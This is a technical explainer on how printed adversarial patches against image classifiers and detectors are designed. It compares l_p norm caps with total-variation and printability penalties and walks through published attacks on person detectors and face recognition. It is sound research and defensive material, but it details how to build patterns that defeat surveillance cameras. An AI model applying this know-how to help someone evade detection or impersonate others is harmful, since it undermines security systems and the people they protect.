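# Smoothness penalties and l_p norms in physical adversarial perturbations

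## From altered pixels to printed patterns

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, or to an object in front of a camera, that causes a computer-vision model to make a mistake. The model may be a classifier, which gives the whole image one label, or a detector, which puts boxes around the objects in it. Researchers first made these changes in the image file by shifting pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. Later they printed patterns on paper, stickers and clothing and put them in front of cameras.

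Designers of digital attacks usually cap the size of the change to an image with an l_p norm, which is computed from the pixel values alone. For printed attacks, they usually drop or loosen that cap and instead penalise abrupt colour changes and colours that a printer cannot produce.

### The digital problem

Let x be the clean image, a list of colour values between 0 and 1, and y its correct label. The perturbation is δ, so the model receives x + δ. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. In these symbols the standard problem, as Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, state it, is

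$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The constant ε is the perturbation budget, the largest norm that δ may have. The l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any colour value, so ε = 8/255 means that no value may move by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The l_2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same norm as a small change to many. Neither norm depends on where the changed pixels are.

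The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then moves the pixel by ε in that direction. Stronger methods repeat this many times with smaller steps and clip the result back into the budget. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead maximises the probability of one particular wrong answer.

The size of the perturbation δ can also be penalised instead of capped. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the distance between the model's output and the wrong answer, plus a constant times the norm of δ. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) adapted this formula for printed attacks, keeping the attack term and the weighted penalty but changing the quantity penalised.

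All these methods need the gradient of the loss, and computing it requires the model's architecture and parameters. An attacker who knows these has white-box access, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a common workaround, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on those images and outputs and then attacks the substitute. This relies on the tendency of adversarial images to fool other models too. The attacker can also estimate the gradient from many queries. A white-box success rate is therefore close to a worst case for the model under attack, and it can greatly overstate how well the same pattern works against a different model.

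### Through the printer and the camera

A digital attacker edits the image after the camera has taken it. A physical attacker has to act before the image is taken and cannot control the print-and-capture chain, the steps between the digital pattern and the model's input. Each step alters the pattern.

A printer can reproduce only a limited set of colours, its gamut, and replaces the rest with nearby colours. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the average chroma, or colourfulness, was about 46% lower than in the file. This figure is for one printer and one material, but some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The ink then spreads as it soaks into the paper, so neighbouring dots run together, sharp edges become short gradients, and the finest detail is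 lost.

In a real scene, the light tints and scales every colour in the print, and glare adds white. Distance degrades the pattern more. The width of an object in the photograph is its real width times the focal length, divided by the distance, so a pattern twice as far away covers half as many pixels across. Shrestha and colleagues design decals for vehicle roofs seen from the air. Their decal has 256 colour squares along a side of two metres. At 5.6 cm of ground per camera pixel, it covers only about 36 pixels across, and each pixel averages a block of roughly seven squares by seven. A checkerboard of single squares would therefore appear as a flat colour, while a stripe thirty squares wide would still be visible as a stripe about four pixels wide.

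The lens blurs what is left by spreading each point of light over a small disc. The sensor then measures the light on a grid of cells and adds noise. On most colour sensors, each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the camera estimates the two missing colour values from neighbouring cells. Its software also corrects the colour balance, applies a contrast curve, suppresses noise and sharpens edges. Noise suppression is particularly damaging to digital perturbations because it removes low-amplitude variation between pixels. The image is then compressed, commonly as a JPEG, which splits it into small blocks, separates coarse from fine variation in each block, and rounds the fine variation most heavily.

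The last step is resizing the image to the model's input size. Sharif and colleagues attacked face-recognition models that take 224-by-224-pixel images, in which a pair of eyeglass frames covered about 6.5% of the pixels, or roughly 3,300.

Most of these steps either average neighbouring points or shift colours. Broad shapes survive the averaging, and patterns that do not depend on exact hues survive the shifts.

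The changes a digital attack makes can be too small to survive printing. When Sharif and colleagues let a digital attack alter a whole face, it needed an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9, more than thirteen times as much, even though a scanner has steady light and almost no distance to the page.

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, compared the same patches pasted into images and printed as stickers, using five objects and two detectors. The detectors' average confidence in the true object was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the pasted patch and 0.90 with the printed one. Less than a quarter of the effect survived printing, even with an industrial printer costing about $35,000 and a camera only half a metre away. They also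 photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds. On average, 78.26% of the pixels differed between consecutive photographs, though this figure overstates the variation because it counts even the slightest difference. But the largest single change averaged about 75 steps out of 255, so a perturbation with an l_∞ budget of 8 steps cannot be relied on to reach the detector with its intended values.

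### Why the cap fits badly

In a digital attack, the perturbation δ can change every pixel in the image. A physical attacker controls only one surface, such as a sticker or a shirt, and can't change the road, the sky or the passers-by around it.

Another problem with the cap is that it limits the change in the model's input, while the attacker controls only what is printed. Changes small enough to satisfy a tight cap are also the least likely to survive printing and capture by a camera. Wei and colleagues note more generally that a physical perturbation has to be strong enough for a sensor to register. The norm doesn't help to choose among strong perturbations either, because shuffling the pixels of δ leaves it unchanged. A smooth pattern and a noisy one can have the same norm but differ considerably in how well a camera captures them.

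A printed attack with a small perturbation can still work under favorable conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, recount that Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary digital examples, photographed them nearly head-on with guide marks for cropping, and still fooled a classifier. Other groups then found that such examples often fail when the viewpoint or lighting changes. Keeping the perturbation small becomes harder as the attack has to survive a wider range of conditions.

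### The common physical objective

Most printed attacks use a patch, a perturbation confined to one region, inside which colours may change freely. Let p be the pattern that goes to the printer and m a mask, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The altered image is (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Rearranged, this gives δ = m ⊙ (p − x), which is zero outside the region and has no limit inside it beyond the range of valid colours. The designer then solves

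$$\min_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[L_{\text{atk}}(x,p,t)\big]\;+\;\lambda_1\,S(p)\;+\;\lambda_2\,C(p)$$

The attack loss L_atk is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants. Here t is one random transformation of the pattern, such as a rotation or a change in brightness, and 𝔼 is the average over many images and transformations.

S is the smoothness penalty, most often total variation (TV), which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It favours shapes coarse enough to survive the chain's averaging steps. C is the colour penalty, most often the non-printability score (NPS), which grows as the pattern's colours get further from those on a list of printable colours.

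The penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts relative to the attack objective. A weight of zero removes the penalty, while a very high weight makes the optimiser return a flat, printable rectangle that does not fool any model. Designers usually find a value in between by trial. Sharif and colleagues used 0.15 for smoothness and 0.25 for colour, and explained that a broad search would have taken too much computation. These values do not transfer between papers, because some designers sum the penalty over all pixels and others take the mean.

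The averaging in the first term is called expectation over transformation (EOT) and comes from Athalye and colleagues. At every step of the optimisation, they draw fresh random transformations, apply them to the current pattern, compute the loss on each result, and backpropagate the average gradient to the pattern, so the simulated transformations must be differentiable. In a simulated test on 1,000 images, with random changes of scale, rotation, position, brightness and noise, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of cases on average. For 3D-printed objects, they widened the ranges, letting brightness vary by a factor of 0.5 to 2 and, to cover printing errors, each colour channel by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3.

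A perturbation made with EOT is not guaranteed to work outside the transformations that the designer chose. Athalye and colleagues also observed that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. They still penalised the distance between the altered and the original object, so EOT is compatible with a distance measure, but it makes a tight limit on that distance harder to meet.

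If the simulation reproduced the whole chain, the two penalties would be much less necessary. Fine detail would vanish in every simulated photograph and so would not help the attack, and unprintable colours would become printable ones before reaching the model. Real simulations are much cruder. Shrestha and colleagues model inks, surface reflectance, glare and light in their print chain, but neither ink spread nor compression. *CAAP* (2026), an attack on palmprint recognition, simulates fluctuating light and sensor noise but keeps both deliberately mild. The penalties stand in for the steps that the simulation leaves out. A smoothness penalty can also remove noise left over from the start of the optimisation. Detail that the simulated camera averages away receives hardly any gradient, so if the optimisation starts from random noise, much of that noise may remain unless some other term removes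 it.

### A patch against a person detector

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, give a clear instance of the whole scheme. They designed a square of about 40 by 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body, so that the detector YOLOv2 no longer finds the person. Their objective is

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \beta\,L_{\text{tv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{nps}}$$

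Here β has the same role as λ₁, and α the same role as λ₂. YOLOv2 divides an image into a grid and, for several candidate boxes in each cell, produces a score for how likely the box is to contain any object. L_obj is the highest such score in the image, so minimizing it targets the most confident detection first.

Thys and colleagues ran the detector over photographs of pedestrians and placed the current patch at a fixed position in each box the detector drew around a person. They altered the patch at random by rotating it up to 20 degrees either way, changing its size, brightness and contrast, and adding noise. They then backpropagated through the detector, keeping its parameters fixed, to update the patch's pixels, which had started as random values. They mention that a camera may blur a patch, but they don't include blur in their list of transformations. Apart from some averaging when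 the patch shrinks, only the TV term protects against blur.

Pasting the patch into test images cut the detector's recall, the share of people it found, from 100% to 26.46%. The starting figure is 100% by construction, because the detector's own boxes on the clean images served as the correct answers. A patch of random noise is a better baseline, and it left recall at 87.14%. A variant that attacked the "person" class score instead of the object score lowered recall only to 77.58%, so the choice of attack loss matters a lot.

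These figures come from digital tests, which applied the same kind of random alterations as the training. For the printed patch, Thys and colleagues give no success rate, only video footage and their judgement that it works "quite well" if the person holds it in the right place. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) argues more generally that digital tests, however varied, do not remove the need for physical ones. Thys and colleagues also report no run without the TV term, so their results cannot show what smoothness contributed. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design.

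### Where the terms came from

Sharif and colleagues introduced both the TV and NPS penalties to the field with eyeglass frames that made face-recognition models misidentify the wearer. They wanted smooth frames partly because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels, and partly because natural images are smooth, so a smooth pattern would look less suspicious. NPS was new, but TV was older, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) credits it to Mahendran and Vedaldi. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) records that an attack on road signs soon adopted NPS. Thys and colleagues adopted both penalties. By 2023, Mei and colleagues could present the sum of attack loss, TV and NPS, with a further term for camouflage, as the general formula for a printed patch. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully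 Unmanned Stores* (2025) still uses both penalties for much the same reasons.

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) called their own earlier objectives "ad hoc" and instead trained a neural network on pictures of real eyeglasses. Shrestha and colleagues (2026) keep the original printability score for comparison with other work, but give it a weight of only 0.02. Their optimisation relies on colours measured from the printer and on a form of TV that preserves the edges of a chosen design.

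## What l_p norms and total variation measure

A smooth perturbation and a noisy one can have identical l_p norms but very different total variation, even on a grid of 64 pixels.

### The norms

Write the perturbation δ as a list of values δ₁, …, δₙ, with one value per pixel in a grey image and three in a colour image. Four norms are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\},\quad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\quad \|\delta\|_2=\Big(\sum_i\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},\quad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

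The l_0 norm counts the changed values, and the l_1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of the changes. (l_0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same.) The l_0, l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms can rank the same two perturbations differently. For example, changing one grey pixel by 0.8 and changing 64 grey pixels by 0.1 each give an l_2 norm of 0.8. The single-pixel change is smaller in l_0 (1 against 64) and l_1 (0.8 against 6.4), but larger in l_∞ (0.8 against 0.1).

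Shuffling a perturbation's pixels leaves its l_0, l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms unchanged, because a count, a sum or a maximum is the same in any order. The signs of the changes make no difference either, because the formulas use only absolute values and squares. An l_p norm therefore depends only on how many changes there are of each magnitude.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that l_p norms treat all pixels the same, although the pixels that form edges matter more than others. He adds that slightly rotating or shifting a picture produces a large l_p distance from the original, even though the picture still shows the same thing.

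### Three forms of total variation

Let u be an image, which may be the perturbation or the finished pattern. Let h be the difference between a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, and v the difference between it and the pixel below. Pixels in the last column have no right-hand neighbour and pixels in the last row have none below. Getreuer (2012), in *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman*, sets those missing differences to zero. Three versions of TV then follow:

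$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{iso}}(u)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{h_{ij}^2+v_{ij}^2},\qquad \mathrm{TV}_{\text{aniso}}(u)=\sum_{i,j}\big(|h_{ij}|+|v_{ij}|\big),\qquad \mathrm{TV}_{\text{sq}}(u)=\sum_{i,j}\big(h_{ij}^2+v_{ij}^2\big)$$

Anisotropic total variation is at least as large as isotropic total variation and at most √2 times as large. The squared form behaves quite differently, especially at edges.

If a row of pixels goes from 0 to 1 in a single step, its isotropic and anisotropic TV are both 1. If it climbs in ten steps of 0.1, they are still 1. The squared form gives 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the ramp. Softening an edge therefore doesn't reduce either unsquared form, and minimising them tends to produce flat areas with crisp borders. Minimising the squared form strongly favours spreading each edge into a gradient.

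The reverse is true of faint noise, where one hundred differences of 0.01 add up to 1 in the unsquared forms but only 0.01 in the squared form. A squared penalty therefore penalizes bold edges heavily and faint noise lightly. This suits printed patterns poorly, because faint noise is the first detail a camera fails to capture.

The direction of an edge also affects the penalty. In the anisotropic form, a diagonal edge that crosses 100 rows contributes 200 times its contrast, although it is only about 141 pixels long, so the penalty favours horizontal and vertical borders. Getreuer notes that the isotropic form does not change when a continuous image rotates, but this holds only approximately on a pixel grid. With the differences used here, such an edge contributes 141 times its contrast along one diagonal and 200 times along the other.

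Implementation details can also change the result. The square root in the isotropic form of total variation has no derivative where both differences between neighbouring pixels are zero, so some algorithms add a small constant under the root. This affects printed attacks such as the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues, which started from one solid colour, where every difference is zero.

Total variation also depends on which pixels are subtracted. The central difference compares a pixel's left and right neighbours and skips the pixel itself. Getreuer advises against it because it misses thin structures. For example, a line one pixel wide has zero variation at the line itself. The central difference also misses a checkerboard of single pixels, since the two neighbours of any pixel inside it have the same colour. A smoothness penalty should suppress checkerboards, but one built on central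 differences would allow them.

### From denoising to attacks

TV entered image processing as a way to remove noise. Chan, Esedoglu and colleagues credit the first TV-based restoration models to Rudin, Osher and Fatemi's *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms* (1992). That paper assumes the standard deviation of the noise is known. It minimizes isotropic TV over all pictures that have the same average brightness as the noisy one and differ from it by the amount that standard deviation implies.

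Earlier methods had minimised squared derivatives because the resulting linear equations are easy to solve. Rudin and colleagues found the results disappointing and minimised TV instead, which removed spurious oscillations and kept sharp edges. On a picture of a tank with added noise, they report that this gave clearer edges than a Wiener filter, a standard linear method. The Wiener filter also left oscillating artefacts. They judged the results only by eye, and conceded that the preference for TV over least squares might be "at least partly psychological".

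Getreuer writes the denoising problem in a form close to the attack objective:

$$\min_u\;\mathrm{TV}(u)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (f_i-u_i)^2$$

Here f is the noisy picture. The squared l_2 distance keeps the result close to f, and the TV term makes it smooth. The weight λ multiplies the distance term, so a larger λ means less smoothing, the opposite of its effect in a printed attack.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, replaced the distance term. They wanted to know how much of a picture the internal values of a neural network retain. Starting from random noise, they used gradient descent to find an image that produced the same internal values as a given photograph, with a TV term to keep the result similar to a natural picture. They wrote TV with an adjustable exponent:

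$$\sum_{i,j}\big(h_{ij}^2+v_{ij}^2\big)^{q/2}$$

Setting q = 1 gives the isotropic form and q = 2 the squared form. With q = 1, isolated spikes appeared in the reconstructions. The network subsamples the image, so only certain points have to take particular values. TV depends on how much the brightness changes between two points, not on how abruptly, so a sharp change around a very small perimeter gives the lowest penalty. Setting q = 2 removed the spikes but left the picture washed out.

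Mahendran and Vedaldi also remarked that the adversarial perturbations known at the time relied on high-frequency noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. A TV term suppresses such noise. Sharif and colleagues replaced the term that matches internal values with an attack loss and kept the isotropic TV term. They and Thys and colleagues both use q = 1, and the models they attack also subsample, so spikes could in principle appear in printed patterns too. Random shifts and rotations during the optimisation should make this less likely, because the sampled points keep moving across the pattern.

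### A checkerboard and two halves

A grey image of 8 by 8 pixels can be perturbed in a checkerboard pattern or a two-halves pattern. The checkerboard alternates between +ε and −ε from each pixel to the next. The two-halves pattern changes the four left columns by +ε and the four right columns by −ε.

Every pixel changes by ε in both patterns, so both have an l_0 norm of 64, an l_1 norm of 64ε, an l_2 norm of √(64ε²) = 8ε and an l_∞ norm of ε. Each pattern is a rearrangement of the other, because both contain 32 pixels of +ε and 32 of −ε. Those pixels can be arranged in about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways, and for any given p, every arrangement has the same l_p norm.

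Anisotropic TV is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The 8×8 grid has 56 horizontal pairs (7 in each of 8 rows) and 56 vertical pairs. In the checkerboard, all 112 pairs differ by 2ε, so the TV is 224ε. In the two-halves pattern, only the 8 pairs across the middle differ, so the TV is 16ε. A random arrangement of the same pixels averages about 114ε.

If a camera moves back until each of its pixels records the average of a 2-by-2 block of pattern pixels, the checkerboard perturbation disappears, because each block contains two pixels of +ε and two of −ε, which average to zero. Each block of the two-halves pattern lies entirely in one half, so the camera records a smaller image with the same two halves at full strength.

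A third perturbation, a uniform shift, raises every pixel by ε. Its norms equal those of the other two, but its TV is zero.

| Perturbation | l_∞ | l_2 | Anisotropic TV | Isotropic TV | Squared TV | After 2 by 2 averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | ε | 8ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| Two halves | ε | 8ε | 16ε | 16ε | 32ε² | unchanged |
| Checkerboard | ε | 8ε | 224ε | about 167ε | 448ε² | zero everywhere |

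The uniform shift has zero TV however large ε is. Turning a grey panel completely white is one such shift, and anybody would notice it. TV therefore does not limit the size or visibility of a perturbation.

The example depends only slightly on how the blocks line up with the pattern. If they start one pixel further right, the checkerboard still averages to zero, and the two-halves pattern gains one blurred column in the middle. Blocks with an odd number of pixels per side leave a trace of the checkerboard. In the aerial decal of Shrestha and colleagues, each camera pixel covers roughly 7 by 7 squares, so a checkerboard of single squares would keep 1/49 of its contrast, about 2%. Random noise shrinks less than the checkerboard but more than the two-halves pattern, because averaging over blocks of k by k pixels reduces its typical size by a factor of about k.

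Assuming that resizing averages pixels is a more serious simplification, because some methods keep one pixel from each block and discard the rest. If the software keeps the top-left pixel of every 2 by 2 block, the checkerboard becomes a uniform shift of full strength. Fine detail therefore does not always vanish, but the model receives a pattern that looks nothing like the one the attacker optimised.

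TV also depends on contrast. Halving every pixel change halves both the isotropic and anisotropic TV. A checkerboard that changes each pixel by only ε/16 has an anisotropic TV of 14ε, less than the 16ε of the two halves at full contrast, yet averaging still erases it. A low TV therefore indicates a coarse pattern only among patterns of similar contrast. An optimiser can reduce the penalty by making the pattern coarser or by fading it, but only making it coarser helps it survive the camera, so the attack loss has to keep the contrast up.

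### How far one quantity limits the other

The l_1 norm does put a ceiling on the anisotropic TV. Each neighbouring pair (a, b) contributes |δₐ − δ_b|, which is at most |δₐ| + |δ_b|. A pixel belongs to at most four pairs, one with each neighbour, so its absolute value appears at most four times in the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{aniso}}(\delta)=\sum_{(a,b)}|\delta_a-\delta_b|\;\le\;\sum_{(a,b)}\big(|\delta_a|+|\delta_b|\big)\;\le\;4\,\|\delta\|_1$$

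The factor 4 cannot be smaller, because changing a single interior pixel by ε gives a perturbation with an l_1 norm of ε and a TV of 4ε. The checkerboard's TV is 3.5 times its l_1 norm on the 8 by 8 grid, and this ratio gets closer to 4 on larger grids.

No constant multiple of TV bounds the l_1 norm from above, because a uniform shift has zero TV and can have an arbitrarily large l_1 norm. This is still true if uniform shifts are excluded. A perturbation of +ε on one half of an s × s grid and −ε on the other has an l_1 norm of s²ε and a TV of 2sε, so the ratio of the norm to TV is s/2, which grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

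A cap on an l_p norm also caps total variation (TV), but very loosely. On a plain grey surface of 300 by 300 pixels, an l_∞ budget of 8/255 permits a checkerboard with an anisotropic TV of about 11,256. Painting half of the surface black and the other half white changes the pixels far more but gives a TV of only 300, about 38 times lower. Replacing a norm cap with a TV penalty therefore ranks perturbations in a different order rather than loosening the old limit.

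A partial converse holds when TV covers the whole image and δ is zero outside a square region of side s. Each row then starts and ends at zero, so no value in it can exceed half of that row's variation. The same is true of columns, and summing over both gives ‖δ‖₁ ≤ (s/4) · TV. This bound is loose, since for a region 300 pixels wide it allows an l_1 norm 75 times the TV. A penalty computed only inside the patch, as in the formula of Thys and colleagues, omits the changes across the patch's border, so it does not give even this bound.

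### Why a weight means little on its own

A reader can't tell how strong a smoothness penalty is from its weight without knowing whether the penalty sums or averages the differences between neighboring pixels. Thys and colleagues use the sum over all pixels. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* uses the same isotropic formula but divides it by the number of pixels. For a patch of 300 by 300 pixels, the two versions differ by a factor of 90,000.

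If the isotropic variation averages 0.1 per pixel, with colours between 0 and 1, the averaged penalty is 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 and the summed penalty is 22,500. An attack loss such as the detector's highest object score never exceeds 1, so with the summed penalty the optimiser would flatten the patch almost regardless of the detector. The averaged penalty is small enough that the optimiser has to balance smoothness against the attack.

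Total variation (TV) also depends on the range of the pixel values. If the colours run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the isotropic and anisotropic forms are 255 times larger and the squared form is 65,025 times larger. Adding the three colour channels instead of averaging them multiplies the result by another 3. Mahendran and Vedaldi explicitly accounted for the pixel range by setting their TV weight inversely proportional to the number of pixels and to a power of the typical difference between neighbouring pixels. They took this difference to be about 1% of the pixel range.

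Averaging over pixels doesn't make weights comparable between resolutions, however. Suppose a designer stores the same coarse design at 600 by 600 pixels instead of 300 by 300. Its borders are twice as many pixels long and it has four times as many pixels, so the summed TV doubles and the averaged TV halves, even though the printed design is identical.

The scale of the attack loss also matters, because the best pattern depends only on the ratio of the two terms. Sharif and colleagues sum their attack loss over all the photographs of the wearer, so using twice as many photographs with the same weight of 0.15 would roughly halve the influence of smoothness.

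The designer may compute TV from the perturbation δ or from the finished pattern p. Sharif and colleagues compute it from the perturbation, and Thys and colleagues from the patch. On a plain surface the two values are equal, because δ = p − x and subtracting a constant x doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels. On a textured surface, one can be zero while the other is high. Covering a checkerboard with a flat grey sticker gives a finished pattern with zero TV, but the perturbation has the full TV of the checkerboard. Leaving the checkerboard uncovered gives a perturbation with zero TV and a finished surface with high TV. For an opaque sticker, the TV of the finished pattern is more informative, because the printer has to reproduce p and the camera has to resolve it.

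### Surviving the camera is not fooling the model

The two-halves pattern reaches the model intact but may not affect its output. For small changes, the loss changes by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at pixel i and δᵢ is the change to that pixel. Unlike the norms, this sum depends on where the changes are, and unlike TV, it depends on the model.

If a model's gradient is a checkerboard of +1 and −1, the checkerboard perturbation raises the loss by 64ε in the digital image. The two-halves pattern has no effect, because each half covers as many pixels with gradient +1 as with −1. The camera's averaging removes the checkerboard, and the two-halves pattern still has no effect, so a smoothness penalty would have prevented the digital attack without making the physical one work. If the gradient is instead +1 on the left and −1 on the right, the two-halves pattern raises the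 loss by 64ε both before and after averaging, and the checkerboard has no effect in either case.

Real models respond to both coarse and fine patterns, in proportions that neither l_p norms nor TV can measure. A smoothness penalty cannot lower the best achievable attack loss on the images and transformations used in the optimisation, because the unpenalised search already includes every smooth pattern. A penalised run can still do better if the optimiser gets stuck in a poor solution, or if a smoother pattern works better on new images. Otherwise, any benefit must come from parts of the printing and capture process that the simulation omits, and it must outweigh any attack strength lost by suppressing finer detail.

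## Other ways to define and impose smoothness

Plain total variation (TV) treats all differences between neighbouring pixels alike. It penalises noise and a border that the attack needs equally if their total contrast is the same. It also falls when the whole pattern fades, and it ignores the camera's distance. Several groups have designed replacements or additions, but they disagree about what should count as smooth.

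Some of these methods penalise rough patterns, so fine detail stays whenever it lowers the attack loss by more than it raises the penalty. Others impose a hard constraint that prevents the optimiser from producing fine detail at all. A designer can impose such a constraint by building the pattern from a small set of numbers that can only describe smooth patterns, or by letting the optimiser change every pixel and then smoothing the result before the model receives it.

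### Penalties that spare some differences

*Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (Singh, Araki and Kakizaki, 2022) objects that plain TV restricts the pattern from the first step of the optimisation, which slows the optimisation and rules out many usable patterns. It adds that TV treats invisible noise the same as visible noise, and discourages a small smooth area whose colour differs strongly from its surroundings.

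Their penalty ignores pixels that are still close to a reference value. Let M be 1 for a pixel that has moved at least τ from its reference and 0 for any other pixel. With h and v again the differences from the right-hand neighbour and the pixel below, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{h_{ij}^2\,M_{i,j}\,M_{i,j+1}+v_{ij}^2\,M_{i,j}\,M_{i+1,j}}$$

A pair of neighbours counts only if both have moved far enough. If the pattern starts at the reference, the penalty starts at zero and grows only as pixels cross the threshold. A strongly coloured spot on a background that has stayed near the reference has a free border, because every pair across that border includes a background pixel. Two adjacent spots of different colours still incur the full penalty along the line where they meet. (The formula in the paper compares the signed difference with τ, so read literally it would ignore pixels far below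 the reference. The accompanying text describes a deviation from the reference, which fits the absolute difference better.)

The main drawback is that the penalty ignores noise within τ of the reference, however fine it is, and a camera loses faint fine noise first. The penalty also switches on abruptly. Suppose one pixel has moved by 2τ and its neighbour by slightly less than τ. The pair adds nothing to the penalty until the neighbour crosses the threshold, and then it adds about τ at once. The gradient does not reflect this jump, since M is constant on either side of it. Singh and colleagues also note that a very high weight may confine the whole pattern to the neighbourhood of the reference.

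The patterns had an average plain TV of 39.31 without a smoothness penalty, 19.39 with a plain TV penalty and 20.93 with the thresholded version. The exemption therefore made the patterns only slightly rougher than plain TV did, but one can't tell from the averages whether the remaining variation lies in a few bold borders or in faint noise.

Shrestha and colleagues had a different problem with plain TV. Their roof decal starts from a reference design, the anchor, and a plain penalty erases the design's own boundaries along with the noise. They therefore reduce the penalty wherever the anchor a has an edge:

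$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flat}}=\mathbb{E}_u\big[\,\|\nabla p(u)\|\;e^{-\|\nabla a(u)\|/\kappa}\,\big],\qquad \kappa=0.10$$

Here u runs over the pixels, and ∇ stands for the pair of differences between a pixel and its neighbours. The exponential is 1 where the anchor is flat, so the ordinary penalty applies there. It falls to 0.37 where the anchor changes by 0.1 from one pixel to the next, and to 0.007 where the change is 0.5, so there is almost no penalty at a bold boundary.

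This exemption depends on position, unlike the one by Singh and colleagues, which depends on colour. The penalty is lower only for edges that the reference design already has, so it still discourages any new shape elsewhere that would help the attack. It also barely affects noise along the design's boundaries. The method needs a reference design, which many patches don't have.

### A floor under the contrast

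A flat rectangle has the lowest possible TV, so a strong penalty tends to wash the pattern out. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, combine a smoothness term with a minimum spread of colour values:

$$L_{\text{app}}=(\mu-0.5)^2+\max(0,\;\sigma_{\min}-\sigma)+\lambda_{\text{smooth}}\|\nabla p\|_2^2$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the colour values in the patch. The first term keeps the average brightness near the middle of the range. The second is zero when σ is at least σ_min and grows as σ falls below it. The third is the squared form of TV.

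Since σ equals ‖p − μ‖₂ divided by the square root of the number of values, the second term sets a lower limit on an l_2 norm, whereas a digital attack usually sets an upper limit. Like any l_p norm, σ doesn't change when the pixels are rearranged, so noise can meet this limit as easily as bold shapes can. Only the squared TV term favours the shapes. Among grey patterns with the same σ, squared TV is lowest for a single gradual change from dark on one side to light on the other. The two terms together therefore favour broad, soft gradients, and any sharper shape has to come from the attack loss.

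A flat colour can also satisfy the floor, because σ pools the three colour channels. A uniform orange rectangle with red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0 has a standard deviation of about 0.41, even though its neighbouring pixels don't differ at all. The whole penalty is then zero for any floor up to about 0.41, which covers most of the possible range, since values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Computing the standard deviation separately for each channel would fix this.

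It is unclear how much the floor matters in practice. Yan and colleagues give no values for σ_min or λ_smooth, and their ablation study removes only the three attack terms, one at a time.

### Keeping only the low frequencies

A large enough improvement in attack loss can always outweigh a smoothness penalty. One way to exclude fine detail entirely is to represent the perturbation as a sum of waves and leave out those with short wavelengths.

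The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, does this with cosine waves. On an image of d by d pixels, wave number j has the profile

$$\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{d}\Big(i+\tfrac12\Big)j\Big]$$

where i is the pixel's position along the row or column. Wave 0 is flat, wave 1 goes once from light to dark across the image, and higher numbers give finer ripples. A two-dimensional image needs one coefficient for each combination of a horizontal and a vertical wave. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, keep only the lowest fraction r of the wave numbers in each direction and set all other coefficients to zero.

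With r = 1/8 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 28 waves remain in each direction. The optimiser then adjusts 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528, and the shortest remaining wave repeats about every 16 pixels. Because the transform is linear and preserves lengths, the software only has to apply the DCT to the ordinary pixel gradient and discard the high-frequency coefficients. Fading the pattern does not help to satisfy this constraint, as it would with TV, because the short waves are excluded at any contrast.

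Guo and colleagues studied black-box attacks, which have to try many random changes, on digital rather than printed images. They added random perturbations of equal size to 1,000 photographs and recorded how often each kind fooled a standard image classifier. Perturbations with r near 1/8 fooled it most often, and those that used all frequencies fooled it least often. The smaller number of dimensions doesn't seem to fully explain this, because Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, whom Guo and colleagues cite, found that restricting a perturbation to high frequencies didn't bring the same benefit.

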